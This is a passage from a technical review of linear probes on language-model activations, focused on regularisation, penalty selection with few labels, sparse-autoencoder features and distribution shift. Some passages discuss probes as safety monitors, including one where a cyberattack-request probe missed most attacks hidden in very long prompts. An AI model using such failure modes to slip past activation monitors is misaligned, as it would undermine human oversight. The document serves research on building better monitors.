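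How the examples are split into training and test sets can affect accuracy as much as the choice of classifier. With randomly split examples, the tuned probe beat xRFM on CounterFact by 1.9 points. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about the same subject in the same part of the split, the probe's advantage fell to 0.01 points. Surprisingly, both methods became more accurate, and xRFM gained more than three points. A likely reason is that CounterFact contains both true and false statements about the same subject. If the true statement is in the training set and the false one is in the test set, their shared wording pushes the test score towards the wrong label. This would reduce a flexible classifier's accuracy more, because it can learn more about individual subjects.

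In the same experiment, a hyperplane could separate the classes in the training data perfectly in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. This is less informative than it looks, because even random labels are almost always separable when there are fewer than two examples per dimension.

### How stable the directions are

Researchers who reuse a probe's direction, for instance to steer a model by adding it to the activations, also want the direction to stay the same when the training data change slightly. Gao and colleagues dropped a random 20% of the examples, retrained the probe, and repeated this 20 times. For each combination of three models and all six datasets, they averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions. The median over these 18 settings was 0.99 for the mean difference, 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the probe with C = 1.

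These numbers are high partly because the training sets overlap. Two random subsets that each contain 80% of the data share 80% of their examples. For a mean-difference probe on equal-noise activations, this overlap alone gives a cosine similarity of 0.8, even if the labels are random. The numbers therefore can't be compared with the cos²θ that theory gives for separate training sets.

Stability is also a poor guide to accuracy. The mean difference had the most stable direction but the lowest average accuracy. This would be expected if a few high-variance components dominate its direction, because the same components would dominate in every subset. Comparing the tuned and untuned logistic probes is more useful, since both use the same loss and the same standardised inputs. Tuning improved accuracy, and it improved stability in 15 of the 18 settings.

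### Does accuracy depend on n/d?

The subsampling test described at the start is the most direct check of the proportional theory on real activations. Gao and colleagues found a median rank correlation of 0.86 between predicted and measured accuracy. The test covered 12 cases, one for each combination of two models, three datasets and two layers, with six sample sizes in each case.

The prediction does not come from n/d alone. It takes these steps:

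1. Train an auxiliary classifier by cross-fitting, so that it never scores an example it was trained on, and treat its score U as a stand-in for the hidden "true" score.
2. Train the probe on the subsample and fit its score S as a linear function of U.
3. Measure how much S varies around that line.
4. Put the slope and the residual variation into the teacher–student formula for accuracy.

The method measures how well the trained probe agrees with another classifier and converts that agreement into an accuracy. This tests the last step of the theory, which derives accuracy from alignment. It doesn't test the harder step of calculating the alignment from n/d, λ and the signal strength before training.

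The correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each uses only six points, and six random points have a rank correlation of at least 0.6 about one time in eight. The lowest of the 12 values was 0.60. Reporting only the penalty with the highest correlation in each case biases the results upwards. That penalty was at least 100 times scikit-learn's default in 11 of the 12 cases, and it need not be the one with the best accuracy. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a formula that overestimated every accuracy by ten points could still have a correlation of 1.

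### Learning curves that start at ten labels

Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, tested linear probes with very few labels on 17 text classification tasks, including spam, irony and the stance of central banks. They trained penalised logistic regression on the final-layer activations of Llama 2 7B, which have 4,096 dimensions. Before extracting the activations, they put each text in a short prompt that stated the task, such as a question about whether a tweet is ironic. They drew each training set at random 50 times. The average accuracy over all tasks, some of which have three or four classes, was 69% with 10 labels, 80% with 100 and 83% with 400.

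These results rule out equal noise in all 4,096 dimensions. On film reviews, the probe was 85% accurate with ten labels and 90% accurate with 100. If the noise were equal, the ten-label result would require s ≈ 4.6, and 100 labels would then give 99.7% accuracy.

The formula for unequal noise does much better. Wang and Jiang's expression for the mean-difference probe can be rewritten as

$$\text{error}=Q\!\left(\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+D/n}}\right),\qquad a^2=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{v},\qquad D=\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^4}{v^2},$$

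where v is the within-class variance along the mean difference. It has the same form as the equal-noise formula, but an effective dimension D replaces d, and a is the separation the probe would reach with unlimited labels. If the concept lies along high-variance components, v is large and D can be far smaller than d.

The accuracies at 10 and 400 labels determine a and D, and the accuracies at label counts in between test the fit. The table shows six of the ten two-class tasks.

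| Task | 10 labels | 400 labels | Effective dimension D | 100 labels, formula | 100 labels, measured | Limit for unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 85% | 91% | 13 | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Headlines | 79% | 88% | 17 | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| Hate speech | 59% | 72% | 26 | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Irony | 70% | 86% | 46 | 83% | 82% | 87% |
| Clickbait | 86% | 99% | 246 | 98% | 97% | 99% |
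| Spam | 69% | 93% | 275 | 88% | 90% | 95% |

Across all ten tasks, the formula's predictions are within three percentage points of the measured accuracies at 30, 100 and 250 labels. The test is only rough, because the published accuracies are rounded to whole percentage points and Buckmann and Hill used logistic regression instead of the mean difference. But the fitted effective dimensions are between 10 and 275, far below the 4,096 available, so 100 labels often provide several per effective dimension even though n/d is only 0.02.

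The prompt probably contributes to this. The first ten principal components held 58–79% of the variance with the prompt and 24–50% without it. In the two datasets where Buckmann and Hill tried different wordings, prompts with few or no instructions lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points when labels were scarce. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and positive film reviews. They also found that asking the model about the concept after the text, and probing the last token of the question, helped most when there were few labels.

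Asking the model about a concept takes extra computation, which removes one advantage of probes. However, if the question comes after the text, the model can process the text once and reuse that work for several concepts. In Tillman and Mossing's tests, putting the question after the text worked almost as well as stating the task both before and after it.

### Which penalties worked

Buckmann and Hill found that accuracy changed little with λ but was consistently highest at the weakest penalty they tried, with both 10 and 100 labels. That penalty was still strong, so the result does not show that weak regularisation is best. They used the default sequence of penalties in the R package glmnet. For ridge penalties, that sequence starts very high, and with fewer examples than dimensions it stops at a hundredth of its starting value. For their two-class tasks, the last value is a λ of roughly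 1 to 5, which is at least 100 times scikit-learn's default of 0.01 for 100 labels.

Tillman and Mossing used scikit-learn and found that C = 0.001, a penalty 1,000 times the default, worked best for raw activations. The two results agree in direction, but their values can't be compared closely because λ depends on the scale of the activations, and GPT-4o's scale is not public. Neither result supports an infinite penalty. Buckmann and Hill's accuracy was still rising at the lowest λ they tried, so the best value may be lower.

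These results fit the theory for uneven spectra better than the theory for equal noise. When the concept lies partly along high-variance components, a fairly strong penalty discards little signal and keeps the probe from relying on the thousands of low-variance ones. When Buckmann and Hill replaced the activations with principal components, 30 to 50 components were often enough for the highest accuracy at the larger sample sizes. Adding more, lower-variance components sometimes reduced accuracy. The drop came with fewer components and was much larger when they rescaled all components to the same variance, a form of whitening.

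The experiments also included probes with an L1 penalty, which selects a few individual coordinates. These probes generally did worse than those with the squared-norm penalty when labels were scarce. With more labels, they often nearly matched or matched them, sometimes using fewer than 5 of the 4,096 coordinates. This fits the earlier calculation for sparse signals.

### Alternatives to the squared-norm penalty when labels are scarce

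Besides using a penalty, one can add prior knowledge to a probe by describing the activations in a better set of coordinates, such as the features learned by a sparse autoencoder. If one of those features matches the concept, a probe should need very few labels to find it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 two-class datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising the phrase "living room" to judging whether one sentence implies another. They trained the probes on the last token's 3,584-dimensional activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples.

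They compared two sets of methods. The basic set contained:

- logistic regression with a squared-norm penalty
- unpenalised logistic regression on up to 100 principal components
- nearest neighbours
- boosted decision trees
- small neural networks

The larger set added logistic probes with an L1 penalty on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the classes. For each dataset and sample size, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation AUC from each set and compared the two on test data. This imitates a practitioner who must choose a method without seeing the test results.

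Adding the autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any sample size, and the same was true on Llama-3.1-8B. The selection procedure often chose them when labels were scarce, but mainly because several methods had perfect validation scores and it broke ties in favour of the autoencoder probes. With 1,024 labels, where the dataset had that many, it chose them for only 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUC fell slightly. At this sample size, plain logistic regression had the highest test AUC more often than any other basic method.

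A dictionary of interpretable features was therefore not useful prior knowledge for the typical dataset, probably for two reasons. First, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes improved with more features, which suggests that many concepts do not match one or a few dictionary entries. Second, the logistic probe builds in some prior knowledge, because its penalty favours high-variance directions, and the effective dimensions above suggest that concepts often lie in those directions.

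Tillman and Mossing reached a more favourable conclusion about autoencoders. Their probes took the maximum of each autoencoder feature over all tokens in the text, and generally did better than probes on the last token's raw activation. But they also had access to more of the text, an advantage that Kantamneni and colleagues examined on 60 of their datasets. Taking the maximum over tokens raised the autoencoder probes' share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens, through a learned weighting, so most of the apparent benefit came from pooling tokens rather than from the autoencoder.

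### Mean-difference, whitened and logistic directions

The datasets above usually involve one kind of judgement across similar texts. The mean difference can do much worse when the texts vary in ways that also predict the label. For example, the study of conflicting instructions by Balp-Straffon and colleagues covers 41 kinds of conflict, such as an instruction to answer in JSON against one to answer in plain prose. On Llama-3.1-8B, penalised logistic regression reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92 at its best layer, compared with 0.81 for the mean difference and 0.97 for the covariance-corrected mean difference.

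A classifier given no activations, only the kind of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which side made which request, reached 0.80. The mean-difference probe did barely better. Most of its accuracy could come from detecting the kind of conflict, since the model follows the system prompt more readily in some kinds than in others. The covariance correction gives less weight to directions along which the conflicts differ, which may be why the corrected probe does so much better. Its advantage over the same kind of baseline was similar on two other models, at 20 and 16 points.

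The three methods found very different directions. The average cosine similarity across layers was 0.07 between the mean difference and the logistic probe, and 0.30 between the logistic and corrected probes. The logistic and corrected probes were both accurate despite their low similarity. Many directions can separate the same two classes when some components of the activations vary very little, because a large change in w along such a component hardly changes the scores.

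The covariance-corrected direction was the most accurate, but it was not the best for changing the model's behaviour. On four of the conflicts, Llama followed the system prompt in 13% of its coherent answers. Adding the corrected direction to the activations raised this to 16%, while adding the average of four logistic directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%. The corrected direction may rely on low-variance components that help predict the outcome but have little influence on it.

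Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a closer link between detection and steering for the mean difference. On 36 datasets about a model's behaviour, steering worked more reliably where the mean difference separated the positive and negative activations better. Varying the prompts used to collect the activations changed the direction but had little effect on how well it steered. Accuracy on held-out data is therefore a better criterion for judging a direction as a detector than similarity to another direction, but neither is enough to establish that the direction will steer well.

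### Why nobody sees the interpolation peak

None of these studies reports a rise in test error near the point where the probe can just fit its labels. Most were unlikely to detect one, because the peak appears only when the penalty is very weak and the number of labels is at n = d for the square loss or at the separability threshold for the logistic loss. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) finds peaks at the same two points in simulated data passed through random features.

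Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 1,024 labels in 3,584 dimensions, so their logistic probes stayed well below the separability threshold. Buckmann and Hill also had fewer labels than dimensions, and they used a strong penalty. Gao and colleagues used label counts ranging from below the number of dimensions to above it, but they used logistic loss, and most of their training sets were still separable.

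The covariance-corrected probe of Balp-Straffon and colleagues has the same direction as a ridge classifier with a penalty of only 10⁻⁶. They trained their logistic probe on 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. If the corrected probe used the same examples, n/d would be about 1.2, close to the peak in error. The unpenalised formula would then give only 43% of the separation possible with a known covariance, and a balanced accuracy of 0.97 would require s ≈ 4.5. So either the outcome is very well separated in the activations or the covariance estimate used more data.

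The peak should be easier to find with principal components, since a probe on 100 components needs far fewer labels to reach it. Kantamneni and colleagues trained unpenalised logistic regression on up to 100 components with up to 1,024 labels, but they chose the number of components by validation, which would steer the probe away from any peak. A direct test would fix the number of components at 100, use the square loss with almost no penalty, and increase the number of labels from 50 to 400. The error should rise sharply near 100 labels. If it didn't, the theory would be missing something basic about activations.

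### Why test accuracy does not reveal the gap to the Bayes error

Suppose a probe trained on 1,024 labels in 4,096 dimensions has 10% error, and the noise is equal in all directions. If s = 1.87, no method could do better from the same labels, but if s = 2.5, the lowest error attainable from these labels is 2.5%, so the probe makes four times as many mistakes as necessary. Test error alone can't show which case applies, because the two differ only in the distribution of the activations, which nobody knows for a real concept.

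Wrong labels can make a probe look less accurate than it is. Kantamneni and colleagues examined CoLA, a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with the official label in 25% of cases. In an earlier check by the dataset's creators, human judges disagreed with 13% of the labels. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect detector of grammaticality would appear to have 25% error, and tuning λ would not remove it.

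Shortcuts in a dataset can lower its Bayes-optimal error. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A single autoencoder feature that responds mainly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82. The Bayes-optimal classifier for this dataset would also use the punctuation, so its error would be too optimistic a target for a detector of machine-written text.

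### Ways to bound the gap

If a nonlinear probe has lower expected error than a linear one trained on the same labels, the linear probe's error exceeds the attainable Bayes error by at least the difference, because the attainable Bayes error can't be higher than the expected error of any method trained on those labels. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this lower bound is close to zero. The tuned logistic probe was on average 0.3 points more accurate than the nonlinear xRFM at the best layer, and xRFM's largest average advantage on any dataset was 0.4 points. The comparison slightly favours the logistic probe, because they refitted it on the training and validation data together but fitted xRFM on the training data alone.

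Averaged over all layers, including those where the concept is harder to read, xRFM was more accurate than the linear probe on Cities for every model, by one to four points. Some layers evidently contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't fully use. Choosing the best layer largely removes this problem.

A linear and a nonlinear probe with similar errors could both be far from the Bayes-optimal detector. Nonlinear probes need labels too, and with 64 examples they may do worse than a linear probe even if the best possible detector is nonlinear.

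Learning curves can give an approximate upper limit on the gain from better regularisation. If a probe with unlimited labels would match the oracle, its error is the lowest any method could achieve with fewer labels. For film reviews, the curve fitted to Buckmann and Hill's results levels off at about 9% error, and the probe already had 10% error with 100 labels, so better regularisation could gain at most about one percentage point. For spam with ten labels, the same reasoning allows a gain of up to 26 points, but most of that is probably unattainable because ten labels don't reveal the direction well enough.

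This limit overestimates the oracle's error if the curve levels off too early. In the worked example with 41 high-variance directions, the mean-difference probe would level off at 2.3% error, while the oracle's error is 0.26%. A curve measured up to 400 labels may likewise miss information in low-variance directions, which a probe can use only with thousands of labels. It is safer to extrapolate the curves of several kinds of probe and take the lowest limit.

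Planting an artificial concept in real activations avoids some of this guesswork. The procedure could look like this:

1. Collect activations from about 20,000 texts of the kind the probe will see in use, with no concept that needs labelling.
2. Choose a vector μ, add it to a random half of the activations and subtract it from the rest.
3. Train the probe on a small labelled sample and test it on the remaining activations.
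4. Compare its error with that of a probe that uses the covariance estimated from all the activations before the shift.

The experimenter knows the true direction and can place it along high-variance components, along low-variance ones or evenly across all of them. The length of μ should make the planted concept about as easy to detect as the real one with the same number of labels. If the probe performs nearly as well as the reference in every placement, its penalty is probably adequate. If it performs much worse than the reference when the shift is spread evenly, as the mean difference does in the worked example, the gap for the real concept depends on which components that concept lies along.

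Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, so even this reference probe may not be optimal. Replacing the activations with samples from a Gaussian with the same covariance makes it possible to compute the lowest attainable error exactly, for a given prior over μ. Running both versions shows how much the non-Gaussian structure matters. In both, planting shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas a real concept varies between texts. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest getting ground truth from small models trained on board games, where researchers know which features the model should represent. The concept then arises from training, but its exact distribution in the activations is still unknown.

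## Choosing the penalty with few validation examples

Gao and colleagues gained about three percentage points by tuning λ with hundreds of validation examples. A practitioner with 100 labels might hold out 20. If the probe is 90% accurate, its measured accuracy on 20 examples has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or about 7 points, which is larger than the difference in accuracy between most penalties.

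Testing both penalties on the same 20 examples helps, but often not enough to identify the better one. Suppose the two probes have true accuracies of 90% and 87% and disagree on 7% of inputs. The measured difference has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The better penalty scores higher about half the time, ties about a third of the time and scores lower the rest. Reducing the standard error to half the true difference would take about 300 held-out examples.

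AUC is only slightly more precise than counting errors when both are converted to separation along the probe's direction. At the same level of performance, AUC is about 0.965, with a standard error near 0.04 for ten positives and ten negatives.

Holding out labels also raises the error. With equal noise, s = 2 and d = 4,096, training the mean-difference probe on 80 labels instead of 100 raises its error from 27.5% to 29.5%. The worst choice of λ at 100 labels would raise the error by only about 0.3 points. Retraining on all 100 labels after choosing λ avoids the increase from holding out labels.

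### What C = 1 does to a wide probe

Many practitioners avoid tuning by keeping scikit-learn's default of λ = 1/n, or 0.01 with 100 labels. Standardised activations in 4,096 dimensions have a total variance of 4,096. With 100 examples, that variance lies in at most 99 directions, so the non-zero eigenvalues of the sample covariance average about 41. A ridge classifier adds λ to each eigenvalue, so a λ of 0.01 barely changes them.

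The logistic probe is nearly unregularised too. In the equal-noise example, the default penalty lets every training margin grow to about 6.5, so the probe assigns each training label a probability of over 99.8%, yet it classifies only 72% of new examples correctly.

Papers from 2026 still use this default. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on standardised activations with 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. Each fold had 375 or 400 training prompts, so λ was about 0.0025, while the non-zero eigenvalues averaged between 9 and 14. The study mainly tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models derived from it, and the AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set. Both sides of that comparison use the same penalty, so a poor choice matters less.

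The choice of penalty could matter more in the comparison with a text-only classifier, which Tsatsos also trained at C = 1. That classifier uses weighted word or character counts. If each text's counts are scaled to a vector of length 1, as scikit-learn's routine does by default, their total variance is at most 1, compared with several thousand for the probes' inputs. The same C then penalises the text classifier thousands of times more strongly relative to its inputs. The probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, and tuning C for both would show how much of that margin depends on the penalty.

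### How recent studies tune

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* compared eight penalties, each twice the previous one, by the probe's AUC on nearly 20,000 validation sentences, enough to make sampling noise negligible. But these sentences were synthetic, made partly by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, while the final tests used sentences from linguists' benchmarks.

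Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, tried 13 penalties between 0.0001 and 100 for probes that judge whether a document answers a search query. They kept all documents for a query in the same part of the split. In their multilingual experiments, each language had about 100 validation examples, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 4 points.

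For their main English dataset, they also measured how much lower Cohen's κ was when they chose the layer on validation data instead of test data. Cohen's κ is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The loss averaged 0.013 over six models and three definitions of relevance. This dataset had more than 11,000 query–document pairs, so the result is only weak evidence about choices made with 20 labels.

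Kantamneni and colleagues chose among ten values of C between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵, with a procedure that depended on the number of labels:

- up to 3 labels: highest AUC on the training data
- 4 to 12: cross-validation that leaves out two examples at a time
- 13 to 128: six-fold cross-validation
- more than 128: one split, with 20% of the labels for validation

With two or three labels in thousands of dimensions, a probe trained with nearly any penalty separates the training data perfectly, so the tie-breaking rule determines which penalty is chosen. The choice of C also becomes noisier when the dataset grows past 128 labels, because six-fold cross-validation is replaced by a single split. Cross-validation with 128 labels tests every example once, while a single split of 129 labels tests only 26.

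Cross-validation uses all the labels, but its folds share most of their training data. Tsatsos notes that this makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow, by an amount that can't be estimated from a single dataset. Selection can also be unstable. In the same study, a procedure that used about 400 prompts to choose a layer of Qwen2.5-14B picked layers from 27 to 45, depending on which prompts were left out.

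### Leave-one-out without retraining

Leave-one-out cross-validation trains on all examples but one and tests on the one left out, n times over. A ridge classifier needs only one fit. Let G be the n × n matrix of dot products between centred activations, and let

$$H=\frac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}+G(G+n\lambda I)^{-1},$$

where **1** is a vector of n ones. Multiplying H by the labels gives the training scores, so its diagonal entry H_ii measures how strongly example i's own label affects its score. If v_i is the training margin, the margin without example i in the training set is

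$$r_i=1-\frac{1-v_i}{1-H_{ii}} .$$

The formula is exact if nλ stays fixed when the example is removed. One eigendecomposition of G is enough to evaluate any number of penalties, and with 100 labels this takes a fraction of a second.

For logistic regression in high dimensions, subtracting the shift γc from the training margin gives a good estimate of r, based on the proximal equation introduced earlier. In the equal-noise example at C = 1, this reduces the average margin from 6.5 to about 0.6.

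Counting how many of these margins are negative is misleading when the classes are balanced. Removing an example leaves a majority of the other class, which shifts the learned bias by about 1/n against the removed example. Under a strong penalty, the scores are so small that this shift can make a margin negative.

In the equal-noise example with 50 positives and 50 negatives, the probe's true error is about 28% at every penalty. The leave-one-out estimate would average 30% for a very weak penalty, 32% at λ = 41 and 83% at λ = 1,000, so a practitioner would conclude that strong penalties ruin the probe. Adding 1/(n − 1) to every r_i corrects the shift, as does leaving out one positive and one negative together.

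Even a corrected estimate has a standard error of at least about 3 percentage points with 100 labels and 90% accuracy. Cross-validation has to leave out all tokens from one prompt, or all paraphrases of one sentence, together. The ridge leave-one-out formula extends to such groups by replacing 1 − H_ii with the corresponding block of I − H.

### Generalised cross-validation

Generalised cross-validation replaces every H_ii by the average. Ignoring the bias, and writing e_i for the eigenvalues of G/n, it estimates the squared error on new data as

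$$\text{GCV}(\lambda)=\frac{\text{average squared training error}}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+e_i}\right)^2}.$$

With 100 labels and eigenvalues near 41, the correction multiplies the training error by 4 at λ = 41 and by about 17 million at λ = 0.01, where the training error is almost zero.

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested this estimate on representations from trained and randomly initialised image-recognition networks, using five image datasets. They represented each image by the derivatives of the network's output with respect to all its parameters, and predicted the labels from these by ridge regression. The estimate closely tracked the squared test error over a wide range of dataset sizes and penalties, while formulas based on the norm of the weights or on the spectrum alone often failed.

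The estimate also provably converges to the true squared error under a condition from random matrix theory that does not require Gaussian data. This is encouraging for probes, although derivatives in an image network are quite different from a language model's residual stream.

The penalty that minimises a probe's squared error may not minimise its classification error, however. A strong penalty shrinks all the scores towards zero, which increases the squared error but doesn't change which side of the threshold they fall on. With equal noise, s = 2, d = 4,096 and 1,024 labels, squared error is lowest near λ = 0.1, where the classification error is 10.8%, compared with 7.9% at infinite λ. Choosing λ by squared error would therefore give a worse classifier here, even if the squared error were estimated perfectly.

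Log loss has a similar problem. With 100 labels, the direction of the equal-noise probe hardly depends on λ, but log loss still has a clear minimum near λ = 0.002, where the scores happen to give well-calibrated probabilities. It is better to choose λ for the direction and calibrate the scores afterwards.

A simple alternative is to divide the average corrected leave-one-out margin by its standard deviation and apply Q to the ratio. This gives an estimate of the error that does not depend on the scale of the scores. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the estimate is also more precise than counting errors. At 90% accuracy, it is about as precise as counting errors on 60% more test examples.

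### Using the error formulas directly

The theory gives the error as a function of λ, so another option is to estimate the formula's inputs and choose the λ that minimises the predicted error. Wang and Jiang derive a version that needs only the eigenvalues of the estimated within-class covariance. It assumes that every principal component contributes equally to s², which means that the concept shifts activations more along components with more variance. The unknown separation then affects the error at every λ in the same way, so λ can be chosen without knowing the separation.

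In their simulations with 200 examples, the penalty chosen this way performed about as well as one chosen by five-fold cross-validation. In the earlier example with 41 large directions and 1,024 labels, the rule would give λ ≈ 0.6. The error is then 2.3% when the signal is spread evenly over all directions, which is practically the lowest possible for a ridge classifier. When the signal lies in the large directions, the error is 0.56% instead of 0.26%.

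A more ambitious approach estimates where the concept lies, but it can't simply use the sample eigenvalues in the general formula. With 100 labels in 4,096 dimensions, nearly 4,000 sample eigenvalues are zero even if every true variance is 1. Wei and colleagues also found that the sample spectrum converges slowly for their image representations. Estimating the true spectrum for a probe would take a large sample of unlabelled activations.

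Labels are then needed only to estimate how the mean difference is split between the high-variance and low-variance components, which takes far fewer labels than estimating the direction of the mean difference. In the example with the evenly spread signal, the low-variance components contain 3.96 of the 4 units of ‖μ‖². With 100 labels, noise adds about 20.5 units to the squared length observed there. This amount is predictable, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of 3.96 with a standard error of about 0.5. In the high-variance components the standard error is about 4.5, which is easily small enough to distinguish a negligible signal from one of 392 units.

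So 100 labels can show which of the two situations applies, even though the best ridge classifier trained on them still has 38% error in the evenly spread case. The practitioner can put the two estimates into the error formula and compute the best λ. This works only if the unlabelled activations vary in the same way as the activations the probe will receive.

### Marginal likelihood

Bayesian methods choose λ by asking which value makes the observed labels most probable. In the ridge version, each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance a, and the label equals the score plus noise with variance τ². The penalty is then λ = τ²/(na). Averaging over all possible weights gives

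$$\log p(y)=-\tfrac12\,y^{\top}(aG+\tau^2I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\det(aG+\tau^2I)+\text{constant}.$$

The first term favours a model that can produce these labels, and the second counts against a model that could produce many other sets of labels just as easily. The method uses every label for training and needs no validation set. Logistic regression has no such closed form, so it requires an approximation.

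The chosen λ depends on the prior, which, as with any ridge penalty, suits concepts that lie mostly along high-variance components. For other concepts, the method may choose the wrong λ. The method also treats the labels +1 and −1 as noisy measurements of a continuous score, so the chosen λ depends partly on the scale of the scores, as in generalised cross-validation.

### Fixing or borrowing a penalty

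A practitioner can also set λ in proportion to the variance of the data. On standardised activations, the sample eigenvalues average about d/n when n is below d, so λ = d/n is a moderate penalty for a ridge classifier. The table compares this penalty with the default 1/n at d = 4,096. The first and fourth rows have equal noise and s = 2, and the other rows use the spectrum with 41 large directions.

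| Labels and location of the signal | λ = 1/n | λ = d/n | Best λ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, equal noise | 27.8% | 27.6% | 27.5% |
| 100, spread evenly | 38.3% | 42.2% | 38.3% |
| 100, in the large directions | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 1,024, equal noise | 11.0% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| 1,024, spread evenly | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 1,024, in the large directions | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The moderate penalty λ = d/n is always close to the best, except with 100 labels and an evenly spread signal, where any positive penalty makes the probe worse. For logistic regression, dividing the penalty by four accounts for the lower curvature of the loss and gives C = 4/d, or about 0.001 at d = 4,096. That matches Tillman and Mossing's best value for GPT-4o, though perhaps by coincidence.

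Choosing one λ for a group of similar concepts reduces validation noise. A project with 30 concepts and 20 held-out examples for each has 600 examples for choosing it. At 90% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy estimate falls from 7 percentage points to 1.2. Kavuri and colleagues' data on 23 misconceptions would suit this approach. The concepts should come from the same layer, with the same preprocessing and similar numbers of labels. They should also lie along similar parts of the spectrum, which is harder to check.

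If a related concept has thousands of labels, a practitioner can repeatedly draw 100 of them, train a probe at several values of the penalty λ, and test on the rest. This measures the best λ for that concept at 100 labels with almost no noise. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the new concept is similar enough for the same λ to work well.

### When the deployment data differ

All these methods estimate performance on data like the labelled examples, and the best penalty for other data can be quite different. Consider again the spectrum with 41 large directions and 1,024 labels, and suppose the training data contain both the concept and a shortcut, such as a writing style that happens to accompany the positives. When the probe is used, the shortcut no longer differs between the classes.

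In the first of the table's two cases, the shortcut lies in the large directions, with a squared mean difference of 100, and the concept is spread evenly, with a squared mean difference of 4. In the second, the concept lies in the large directions, with a squared mean difference of 150, and the shortcut is spread evenly, also with a difference of 4.

| Penalty λ | Shortcut in large directions: held-out error | Error in use | Concept in large directions: held-out error | Error in use |
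|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 2.1% | 15.7% | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 22.0% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 39.6% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| → ∞ | 7.3% | 47.8% | 3.9% | 4.3% |

Held-out error is nearly the same with λ = 1 as with almost no penalty, but in use λ = 1 adds six points of error in one case and removes three in the other. When the concept lies in the large directions, a weak penalty does better in validation, although the strongest one works best in use. More validation examples of the same kind would make choosing the wrong penalty more certain.

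Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight datasets with such a shift. They translated some texts into another language, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and tested each probe on 300 changed examples. Logistic regression on raw activations generally performed better than a probe on autoencoder features. The two methods differ in their inputs and type of penalty, so the result doesn't show what λ contributed.

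A follow-up on three of these datasets used a language model to rank eight autoencoder features by relevance, then dropped the least relevant ones. On two of the datasets, keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. This method uses knowledge of the concept to remove shortcuts, which a squared-norm penalty cannot do.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. They chose the layer by cross-validation on the synthetic data and tuned other settings by grid search. A probe that combines tokens with learned weights did best on their development data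 but scored slightly below a simpler probe on the test datasets.

Adding as few as 32 examples from the target datasets to the training data improved performance. If 32 examples were used for validation instead, an accuracy estimate of 90% would have a standard error of about 5 points. A few deployment examples may therefore be more useful for training than for choosing λ.

For some of these experiments, McKenzie and colleagues started from the synthetic probe and trained it for only 20 more passes over the new examples. When there were few new examples, this worked much better than training on them alone. Stopping early keeps the weights near their starting point w₀, much like a penalty on ‖w − w₀‖² instead of ‖w‖². If that penalty is strong, the result stays close to the existing probe instead of becoming a mean-difference probe.

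Kramár and colleagues chose test sets that all differed from the training and validation data. Their linear probe missed 14% of short cyberattack requests but 99% of those embedded in very long prompts. They kept the probe's weights and changed only how it combines token scores, taking the maximum of a moving average instead of the overall mean. The miss rate on long prompts fell to under 2%, although false alarms on harmless long prompts rose from 0.5% to nearly 14%. The direction of w was evidently good enough to detect most of the long attacks, so the choice of λ was not the original probe's main problem.

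They also trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation loss. This typically reduced the weighted test loss by only 0.003, compared with 0.039 from switching from the linear probe to the best architecture. The probe that did best on the test data was often much better than the one chosen.

None of these three sets of experiments varies λ alone, so they don't show whether a stronger or weaker penalty helps under shift. A direct test would be to train the same probe at several penalties and compare the best λ on held-out training data with the best λ on each shifted dataset. The shifted data used by Kantamneni and colleagues would be a convenient place to start, though 300 test examples per dataset are enough to detect only fairly large differences.

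Until someone runs such a test, a practitioner can make validation resemble deployment by holding out whole sources or kinds of text. Tsatsos did this, testing each probe only on prompt types absent from its training data. The number of held-out groups then limits the precision of the validation score as much as the number of examples does, so with eight groups, one unusual group can determine which λ looks best.
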